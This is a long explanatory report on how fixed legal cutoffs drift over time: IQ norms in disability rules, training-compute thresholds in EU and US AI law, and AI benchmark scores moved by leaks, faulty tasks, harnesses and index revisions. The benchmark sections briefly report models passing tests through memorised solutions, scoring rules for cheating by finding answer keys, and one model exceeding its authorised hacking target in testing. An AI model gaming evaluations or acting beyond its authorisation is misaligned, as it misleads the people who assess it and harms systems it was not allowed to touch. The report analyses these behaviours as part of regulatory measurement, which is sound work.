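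Old norms can still hurt a claimant who takes a new test, because childhood scores too old to establish present ability remain evidence of whether the disorder began before age 22. The agency gives the example of a full-scale score of 88 at age 15, which may suggest that the disorder didn't begin by then. Drift wouldn't change that conclusion, since correcting for even 20-year-old norms would lower the score only to about 82. But drift could matter for a childhood score of 76, which the same correction would lower to about 70.

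The Social Security Administration's 2016 rule leaves one way to argue that a test's norms are too old. A qualified specialist or the agency's own medical and psychological experts may conclude that a score does not accurately reflect a person's general intellectual functioning, though the agency's judges are not allowed to. A psychologist could presumably cite the age of the norms as a reason. But since staff can't replace the printed score with a corrected one, the claimant would probably need another test.

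The ban on adjustments is useful in a programme of this size because it prevents arithmetic mistakes like those the federal judge made with Thomas Ferguson's scores, and it stops anyone from adding points for a claimant's ethnicity. It mostly harms people who took a test late in an edition's life, when a score just above the cutoff is most likely to be too high.

The agency has not revisited the policy since the WAIS-5 appeared. The Social Security Administration's *Evaluation of Specific Issues* (2026), a contents page from August 2026, lists the July 2023 instructions as the latest version. The instructions didn't strictly need an update, because they refer to new editions without naming one as current. The agency gave a similar reason in 2016 for keeping the names of developmental tests out of its regulations, saying that publishers revise tests too often for regulations to stay current.

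### Changing the number, the norms or the measure

Social Security could have raised its cutoff in response to drift, but newer norms are a better correction because claimants' scores come from different test editions, some with fresh norms and some with norms 20 years old. If every claimant took a test that scored 6 points too high, raising the cutoff from 70 to 76 would correct the error. With mixed editions, a cutoff of 76 would be right for scores based on the old norms but far too generous for scores based on fresh ones, since about 5.5% of the population scores 76 or below on current norms.

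The Council believed that verbal and performance scores are worse evidence of general intellectual disability than a full-scale score, and the agency changed which score counts for that reason. If the Council was right, new norms would rank people more accurately on the verbal and performance scales, but those would still be the wrong scales to use. The change would have made sense even if the population's average had never moved.

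The effect of a percentile cutoff in law depends on the norms used to calculate it. For instance, federal law limits military recruits by their percentile on the Armed Forces Qualification Test. If officials rank recruits against a new reference population, the law can admit different people even though its wording hasn't changed.

Some legal cutoffs aren't based on test norms that can be updated. Suppose a government restricts exports of computers above a stated speed to keep the most powerful machines from foreign armies. Speed is a physical quantity, so a machine's rating stays the same when other machines improve, though its speed becomes less unusual. Once ordinary office computers reach the cutoff, officials can raise it so that it again restricts only exceptional machines. But if buyers learn to match an exceptional machine by linking a hundred ordinary ones, raising the cutoff makes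 the problem worse, and lowering it restricts every office computer on the market. Officials then need to measure something other than the speed of a single machine.

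## How do the computing-power thresholds in AI law age?

Training compute needs no renorming, because an arithmetic operation is the same in 2026 as in 2023. But developers can afford more operations each year, and they get more capability from each one. The best-known legal thresholds are 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. More models exceed these thresholds every year, and those below them are becoming more capable.

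### What the European rule measures

The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The provider must then assess and reduce the systemic risks, in addition to meeting the duties that apply to any general-purpose model.

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison, as abilities at least equal to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of *Recital 111*. Training a model with more than 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it has these capabilities.

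The definition depends on how a model compares with the most advanced models, while the threshold is a fixed amount of computation. The two agree only as long as the models trained with more than 10^25 operations are also the most advanced. A model that led the field in 2023 doesn't match the best models of 2026, so on a plain reading it no longer fits the definition, even though it still exceeds the threshold.

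Developers can estimate the count for an ordinary language model with a rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* is the number of word fragments it processes in training. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is over the line. Under the recital, developers must also count the compute they use before deployment for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

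According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition, or after it learns that the model will. With the notification, the provider may argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge describes the criteria for this argument as qualitative and discretionary, and the provider has to supply the evidence.

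The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. The recital lists factors to consider, including the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. After six months, the provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. Presumably, it could argue that the model has fallen behind newer ones. Article 52 has no matching procedure for a provider whose model crossed the compute threshold, since that provider makes its case when it notifies the Commission. An old model above 10^25 therefore seems to keep its status until the Commission raises the threshold.

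The Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, which changes details of an EU law without repeating the full legislative process. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no date for a review.

### The American thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. The law firm Davis Polk notes that both states count operations from the original training run and any later training or fine-tuning. Some duties apply to every developer of such a model, and both laws single out large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

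California's legislators expected the threshold to age. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that more models could cross it as computing advances, so the state's Department of Technology must assess the definitions every year and recommend updates. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The legislature would have to make any change to the number. For an earlier bill, SB 1047, a committee of the California State Assembly proposed going further by letting a new state agency update the definition of a covered model itself from 2027. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024.

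In New York, lawmakers rewrote their definition before it took effect. The governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts, and the law applies from January 1, 2027. The first version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations *and* more than $100 million worth of compute, according to JD Supra. If an operation costs *p* dollars, a model was covered when its training compute exceeded

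$$\max\left(10^{26},\ \frac{10^{8}}{p}\right)$$

This threshold would have risen without a new vote as computing got cheaper. Suppose that a training run of 10^26 operations cost $300 million when the law began and that prices fell by 30% a year. The same run would cost about $103 million after three years and $72 million after four. A model would then need about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to be covered, and two years later 2.8 × 10^26.

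The amendment removed that feature. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the new version uses California's definition of a frontier model and covers large developers based on revenue instead of spending on compute. A revenue test keeps small companies out of the heavier duties. But the threshold is a fixed sum, so inflation and growth in the industry will push more developers over it, whereas the cost test had the opposite effect.

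### More models cross the line each year

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They used a database of notable models from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, and built the forecast in steps:

1. They projected the world's total AI compute. The database implied growth of 6.3 times a year and another forecaster had estimated 3.4. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which comes to about 4.1.
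2. They assigned 40% of this compute to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it.
4. They assumed that the largest run takes somewhere between 5% and 50% of the year's total, then drew models at random until they had used up the compute for each size range. They repeated this 1,000 times.

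The table shows their median forecasts with 90% intervals. The first two count columns are running totals, and the last column includes only models released in that year.

| Year | Total above 10^25 | Total above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
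| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Four models in the database had passed 10^25 by the end of 2023. In the terms used for IQ cutoffs, the threshold is loosening quickly.

Comparing 165 with 15 in the last row exaggerates the difference between a fixed threshold and one tied to the largest model, because 165 is a running total and 15 counts only new models. The medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, roughly three times as many as the relative threshold would catch. The difference is still large for a regulator who has to review each model, and it grows every year.

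The number of models above 10^26 follows the number above 10^25 by about two years. The counts for the higher threshold are 24, 47 and 81 at the end of 2026, 2027 and 2028, compared with 23, 45 and 77 for the lower threshold at the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026. If the Commission raised its threshold tenfold at the end of 2026, the number of models above it would drop from 77 to 24, then climb back to 81 by the end of 2028. California and New York, which use the higher threshold, have the same problem as the EU about two years later.

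Kumar and Manning tested their method by "predicting" the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% interval. This is weaker evidence for the forecast than they claim (they call it considerable), because they had chosen the method's main settings from data that included those years. The settings for 2025 to 2028 are also partly guesses, such as how much compute companies will use for running models instead of training them.

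The counts are also only a rough guide to how many models the EU's rules cover. They could be too high because some developers release models only in China, and image and video generators may not qualify as general-purpose. They could also be too low, since the database leaves out models that few people use or cite, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may become responsible for a new one. The forecast is more useful for the trend than for the exact total, because a steep rise is very likely if compute keeps growing at anything like these rates.

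Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a model meets the threshold. Companies rarely publish the training compute of closed models, and no reliable public estimates exist for the leading ones of 2026. Regulators can check more easily because Article 52 requires providers to demonstrate that they have met the condition. The Commission must also keep a public list of models with systemic risk.

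### Equal ability takes less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer operations. They choose better data, change the model's design and waste less of the training run. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a level of ability that took 10^25 operations at the start takes

$$C_t = \frac{10^{25}}{g^{\,t}}$$

after *t* years. With a threefold gain each year, that is 10^25 divided by 27 after three years, or about 3.7 × 10^23.

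| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed three years later for what took 10^25 | Starting-year compute that 10^25 is then worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 5 times | 8 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 10 times | 1 × 10^22 | 1 × 10^28 |

These rates are illustrative. The last column is more worrying for a regulator, because it shows how capable a model can be just before it reaches the threshold, and that level rises every year.

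Researchers can estimate *g* much as psychologists estimate the drift of IQ norms. They find two models of equal ability from different years and compare the compute:

$$g = \left(\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\text{years between them}}$$

If a model from 2023 took 10^25 operations to train and its equal from 2025 took 10^24, efficiency improved by √10, or about 3.2 times, a year. It is harder to decide whether two models are equal, because they may tie on a mathematics test and differ widely at writing software. The rate therefore depends on the test, just as IQ gains were faster on matrices than on vocabulary. A newer model may also have seen the test questions in training, or learned from the answers of a much larger model. Either would make its training look more efficient than it was. An error in *g* also compounds. The table's rates of 2 and 5 times a year differ by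 a factor of 2.5, but after three years the results differ by a factor of about 16.

### Raise it or lower it?

Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, efficiency triples each year, and the Commission wants to keep its 10^25 threshold up to date. After three years, it would have to multiply the threshold by 64, to 6.4 × 10^26, to keep it at the same fraction of the largest run, but divide it by 27, to 3.7 × 10^23, to keep it at the same level of ability. The two results differ by a factor of more than 1,700. Kumar and Manning cite growth of 4 to 5 times a year for frontier models, though it isn't steady. The largest model in the database for 2024 took less compute than the largest for 2023.

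No number in between can track both rank and ability, so someone has to decide which the threshold should track. The Act could be clearer about this, because Article 51 gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of reasons to amend the threshold. Better hardware is a reason to raise a threshold meant to track rank, while better algorithms are a reason to lower one meant to track ability.

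The rest of the text supports reading the threshold as a measure of rank. The definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the Act defines systemic risk as specific to capabilities at that level. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission may update the threshold so that it keeps singling out the most advanced models. On that reading, the threshold should go up.

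A model can therefore stop counting as a systemic risk in law without becoming any safer. If a model from 2023 could help someone do serious harm, it can still do so in 2026, unless society's defences have improved. But if the threshold fell as the same ability came to need less computing power, it would soon be unworkable. By the end of 2023, 54 models in Epoch's database had passed 10^23 operations and 19 had passed 10^24, and the database is least complete for models well behind the leaders. A cutoff of 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026 would cover a great many models, most of which do nothing remarkable.

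### Abilities that training compute misses

Both drifts would be manageable if, at any given time, the models trained with more compute were still the more capable ones. That holds when every developer adopts the same improvements, but the assumption is getting weaker.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, according to Epoch AI. Ranking the two by compute would put the older model first. Developers can now improve a model a lot by training it further after its initial run, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. The laws count all of this compute equally, though an operation in the later training may add more ability than one in the initial run.

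A model can also gain ability from the compute it uses while it works. A model that writes 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before it answers uses about 100 times as much compute as one that writes 1,000, and it may solve problems that the quicker version can't. The European count ends at deployment, so both versions have the same total. Export limits on fast computers have a similar gap, because a buyer can get around them by linking a hundred ordinary ones.

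Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, is an even harder problem for a compute threshold. Suppose the model with 200 billion parameters from earlier writes a trillion word fragments of training text. Writing a fragment takes about two operations per parameter, so the text takes 4 × 10^23 operations to generate. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on it takes another 3 × 10^23. Under the recital, generating synthetic data counts toward the small model's total, but that total is still only 7 × 10^23, a fourteenth of the threshold. It excludes the 1.8 × 10^25 operations of training that made the large model good. The small model won't match the large one at everything, but it may come close on the tasks the developer cares about.

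The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million, as JD Supra explains. The amended definition relies on the 10^26 operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Agreement between the two states makes compliance simpler for developers, but New York gave up the one provision aimed at a known weakness of the compute measure.

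### The case for keeping a compute threshold

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 as an initial filter. As Kumar and Manning summarise the argument, compute is a good way to identify models that may be risky and deserve a closer look, because it is easy to quantify and correlates with capability. A compute threshold can also give earlier warning than a test of the finished model's abilities. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, under the Act's recitals, providers should know before training ends that a model will exceed the threshold, since large runs take so much planning.

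*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, objects that the thresholds favour particular technical approaches and may quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

These positions are closer than they look, because a filter can be useful without being a good measure of risk. It needs to miss few risky models and allow a follow-up review that takes little work. Growth in training runs mostly makes the review harder, since regulators have more models to examine each year. Efficiency gains and distillation cause misses, which extra review staff can't fix because the missed models never reach them.

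Under the EU's rule, a provider whose model crosses the 10^25 threshold takes on the extra duties, not just closer scrutiny, unless it persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Act describes such exemptions as exceptional. This was reasonable when, as the Commission wrote in 2024, a handful of companies developed such models. With 77 models above the threshold, many of them well behind the leaders, the Commission might have to grant exemptions routinely.

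Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either lighten the duties for less risky models while hiring more staff, or exclude some models from the rules. Both ideas address the growing number of models above the threshold. For capable models below it, the EU has to rely on the Commission's power to designate them one at a time. The Commission can use that power only if it notices such models, and their providers don't have to report compute totals below the threshold.

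### Three years at 10^25

In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported that the European Commission would brief member states that September on plans to update the EU's computing-power threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher, to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, known for warning about AI risks, also supported a revision, so the idea had support from people who disagree about how strict AI law should be.

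In an internal note in February 2026, the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an MLex report on the note. The note gave lower priority to the systemic-risk criteria. If the Commission keeps to that order, it will deal with unremarkable models that exceed the threshold before it clarifies how to catch the remarkable models that the threshold misses.

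By April it still hadn't committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. This fits the forecast of 32 new models in 2026, though both are predictions, not counts. He also pointed to a drawback of updating the threshold, since companies want to know in advance which rules will apply to them. A training run takes months to plan, and a developer may size it with the threshold in mind.

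The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, left Article 51 unchanged, so the consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still has the figure of 10^25. On August 2 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on providers of the most advanced models, so the threshold now has consequences it lacked while officials were discussing it. Three years is a short delay compared with the fourteen Social Security took to change how it used IQ scores. But IQ norms drift by only a point or two in three years, while the median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 rises from 4 at the end of 2023 to 77 at the end of 2026.

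Article 51 allows the Commission to assess capabilities with benchmarks and other technical tools, not just compute, and to add such measures by delegated act. The Commission's research service has published an outside study on how to do this, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). Measuring ability directly would catch a distilled model that a compute threshold misses, provided that someone tests the model and the test still distinguishes strong models from weak ones.

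## How do AI benchmark scores age?

If the European Commission adds benchmarks to its compute threshold, it will depend on tests that rarely stay the same for a year. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a model's score is often the share of tasks it completes. Such a score is criterion-referenced, so it can't drift the way an IQ does. But it does depend on the tasks, the marking key, how testers count points and the harness, which is the software that passes tasks to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. In 2026 testers changed all of these on well-known benchmarks, and some models' scores moved by tens of points.

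### Leaked solutions and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from 12 open-source software projects. A model gets a bug report and the code from before a programmer fixed the bug, and writes its own fix. A program then runs hidden tests on the resulting code, which must pass all of them. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers screened 1,699 problems from an earlier version.

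OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) urged developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the slowdown. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Most often, the hidden tests required details that the bug report left out. In one problem, the tests import a function by a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

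The 59.4% applies only to the hardest problems. The flawed problems number 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%, and the leading models were already within 3 points of that.

A model can beat this ceiling if it has seen the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description never clearly asked for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter appeared in a later release of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. Leaks could have produced that gain, but this doesn't prove they did, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

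OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns to see what they could reproduce from memory. All three had memorized some of the solutions. Google's model gave details of one fix when GPT-5 supplied only the problem's identification code. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given hints, although OpenAI used another model to check for that. A bigger limitation is that the exercise shows the models had seen some solutions, but not how much that raised their scores. Psychologists can estimate how much old norms inflate an IQ score and subtract it, but nobody has a comparable figure for a leaked benchmark.

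Testing the same skill on new material gives a rough idea of how benchmark scores age. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because the models might have learned about old flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. Some of the drop may be because the new flaws are harder to exploit. Still, a safety threshold of 50% would flag both models on the old version and neither on the new one.

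### The recommended replacement

In its February article, OpenAI told developers to use another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, while it built new tests. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation later in 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

This audit began with an automatic filter, which flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined each one by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

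If broken tasks only made correct work fail, the highest possible score would have been 72.6%, using the lower count of broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some tests were lax enough to pass an incomplete fix. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks by the engineers' count and 4.1% by the agents'. The February audit could not have found many such cases, because it covered only problems that a model had often failed.

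Faulty items can therefore raise or lower a score, so an official can't safely treat a flawed benchmark's results as a minimum estimate of what models can do.

### Corrected test sets

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, with the hardest in Tier 4. Epoch AI keeps most of the collection unpublished so that models can't train on it. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a second version a month later, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%.

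According to the changelog, Epoch corrected 123 problems in the lower tiers and removed 5. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, so 19 had errors and 43 remained. If each of those errors had made the marking program reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the first version of Tier 4 and 100% on the second. The real effect was probably smaller, because correcting a problem's wording doesn't necessarily change its answer.

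Keeping problems private makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents outside mathematicians from finding mistakes in them. Corrections may become more frequent because stronger models are good at finding errors. OpenAI makes this point about its own audits, which would have been impractical at that scale shortly before.

### Saturation

On the corrected Tier 4, OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra. Epoch keeps 41 of the 43 problems private, and 40 out of 41 is 97.6%, so Astra apparently missed one. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so the result is less independent than it looks. A better model could solve only one more problem than Astra, so whether it met a 98% threshold would depend on that problem and on whether Epoch has the right answer to it.

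AI benchmark scores can age quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI was trying to explain why Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. In September, Astra scored 62.7% under similar conditions and close to 100% under easier ones.

A saturated benchmark can fail to separate models that perform very differently on other tasks. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. On September 4, the company Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its "Intelligence Index", which combines several benchmarks, because leading models had saturated it. In OpenAI's figures for Astra's launch, six models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, so all six would pass any cutoff up to 92%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gets 95.3%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 93.7%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out long jobs by typing commands into a computer,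 Gemini scores 19.1% and Claude 55.8%.

That may be acceptable if the rule is about the science questions themselves. But a high GPQA score no longer identifies exceptional models, which is a problem for a regulator who chose it for that purpose. Raising the cutoff to 95% would include Flash but exclude Fable 5.1.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple two-dimensional games without telling it the rules. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people who played the same games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces Sol's low scores partly to the harness. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from only a list of past moves and some short notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness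 also dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning between moves, and the other summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as much output text.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, then tested Astra with two harnesses. The "Standard" harness is the same minimal set-up for every company's models, while the "Provider Adapter" uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before acting.

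| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With a cutoff of 50%, Astra passes at all six effort levels on the Provider Adapter and at three on the Standard harness. With a cutoff of 80%, it still passes at every level on the Provider Adapter but at none on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no extra reasoning on the Provider Adapter scores 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

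TNW, a technology news site, admits that it, like many others, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large gain. OpenAI's table also puts 99.9% beside 7.8% and explains the difference in a footnote.

ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as measuring different things and will publish both. The Standard harness is fairer for ranking companies' models. The Provider Adapter seems better for a threshold about danger, since people will use a model with whatever memory features make it work best. Using it also raises a difficulty that IQ tests don't have, because someone can write a better harness after a model's release. A model below a threshold in July can then be above it in September without any new training.

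Smaller differences in set-up also matter near a cutoff. In September, Artificial Analysis reported a score of 59.1% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI reported 57.9%, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 56% when it ran the model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so each is worth about 1.5 points, and chance could explain these gaps as easily as the set-up could. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch runs only the 484 problems that work on its own computers and that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. Comparing its January and March scores would mix the effect of that upgrade with any change in the models.

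### How testers count points

The same benchmark runs can give different scores, depending on the scoring method. AutomationBench-AA has 657 simulated office jobs, each with objectives the model must complete and guardrails it must not break. For the headline score, Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for completed objectives, but no credit if the model breaks any guardrail. Astra scores 68.5% by this method and 41.6% if only fully completed jobs count, so whether it passes a 50% cutoff depends on which method is used.

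Testers also have to decide how to score cheating, such as finding the answer key instead of doing the work. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, completes 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. It scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the testers exclude the 20 tasks. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to use the model for work. It is less obviously right for a safety threshold, because breaking into the marking system may be the kind of ability the threshold is meant to detect. In an OpenAI test with a difficult or impossible hacking task, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards.

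Some benchmark scores are norm-referenced after all. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, AI judges compare two models' work and decide which is better. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, and combines them with a checklist score. Artificial Analysis converts the rating for use in its index as follows:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Elo}-500}{2000}$$

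Artificial Analysis converts each model's rating to a score and limits that score to the range from 0 to 1. An older model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, anchors the rating scale at 1000, which converts to 0.25. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when the model enters the index, so later models don't change it. In September 2026 it replaced the AI judges with newer ones, and then changed the statistical method for fitting the ratings. A frozen rating is therefore somewhat like an IQ score based on old norms, because it records how a model compared with the rivals available on one date, according to the judges used at the time.

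### A whole index changes in a week

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmarks, so any of these changes, or a change in the weights, can move it. OpenAI's announcement listed Astra at 61.2 on version 4.1.1. Within days, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.2 and then 4.3, where Astra scored 53. The table compares the scores OpenAI listed with the later ones from Artificial Analysis.

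| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Approximate drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | 14 |

All five models exceed a cutoff of 60 on the older version, but none exceeds it on the newer one, even though nobody retrained them in between. The two revisions added harder tasks, removed GPQA Diamond and raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from about 20% to 45%.

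Subtracting 12 from the cutoff wouldn't fix it, because the models' scores fell by different amounts. On version 4.1.1, Fable 5 passes a cutoff of 62 and Astra fails it. On version 4.3, Astra is 3 points ahead of Fable 5, so Astra passes any cutoff that Fable 5 passes. Astra's lead over Sol also grew from 0.3 points to 6, partly because the new version of Terminal-Bench separates them by 19 points and counts for a tenth of the index. These changes rule out a simple conversion between versions, but leave open whether statistical linking could place both sets of scores on one scale.

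Bigger revisions have had bigger effects. VentureBeat reported that top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 replaced version 3.0 in January 2026. Even a minor update can matter for a model near a threshold. Version 4.1.1 mostly introduced new AI graders and corrected one set of tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

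Artificial Analysis weighs stability against relevance when it revises its index. It deliberately held back changes during several major model launches, and said it revised the index in September because recent progress had been fast. This policy is sensible for a company advising software buyers, but it lets a private firm decide when to revise the index, with no duty to consider a law that cites it.

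### How long a benchmark lasts

The index's version history can be used to estimate roughly how long a benchmark stays useful to people who track the best models. It gives clear dates of addition and removal for nine evaluations removed between January and October 2026. They stayed in the index for 3 to 14 months, with a median of about 9. The index added Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June 2026, for example, and replaced it with version 4.0 in September.

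This estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out evaluations that are still in the index. Evaluations are also dropped for different reasons. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond because of saturation, but in June it changed several tests mainly to put more weight on tasks where a model acts over many steps (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Still, turnover is high. Between version 4.0 in January and version 5.0 in October, Artificial Analysis dropped nine of the ten original evaluations or replaced them with successors. It also updated the tenth, a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience.

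By comparison, about 16 years passed between the norms of the two most recent adult Wechsler tests. The 12-year limit that the National Research Council proposed for IQ norms would be useless for AI benchmarks, and even an annual review, like the one California requires for its AI definitions, could come after a benchmark is obsolete.

Revisions also leave some older models without a score on the latest version. On November 2, 2026, Sebastian Raschka recorded index scores for his online gallery of model designs. Of 110 models, 87 had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a total score on version 5.0. He keeps the earlier scores in a separate field and stores the date of each data pull, because differences between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. A regulator who needs to know whether an older model crosses a current threshold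 may find no score to check.

### What a rule has to name

A score of 60 on the Intelligence Index defines a threshold only if the rule also specifies the version of the test, including which corrections apply. The rule must also specify the harness, the reasoning effort and any limits on time or text. Epoch, for example, ends a FrontierMath attempt after a million tokens. The rule must specify how to score partial credit, repeated attempts and cheating, and it must set a date for the test, because a better harness can raise the score of a model already on sale.

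The longer a rule relies on one version of a test, the more time the questions have to leak and developers have to reach the top of the scale. Artificial Analysis also moves its published results to each new version, so a regulator who kept to version 4.1.1 would soon have to run the old tests itself, with the old graders, for as long as their makers keep them available. If the rule refers to the latest version instead, Artificial Analysis could release models from the rule's duties by changing the test. With a cutoff of 60, the move from 4.1.1 to 4.3 would have released five models in a week.

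## What do AI developers' capability thresholds compare a model with?

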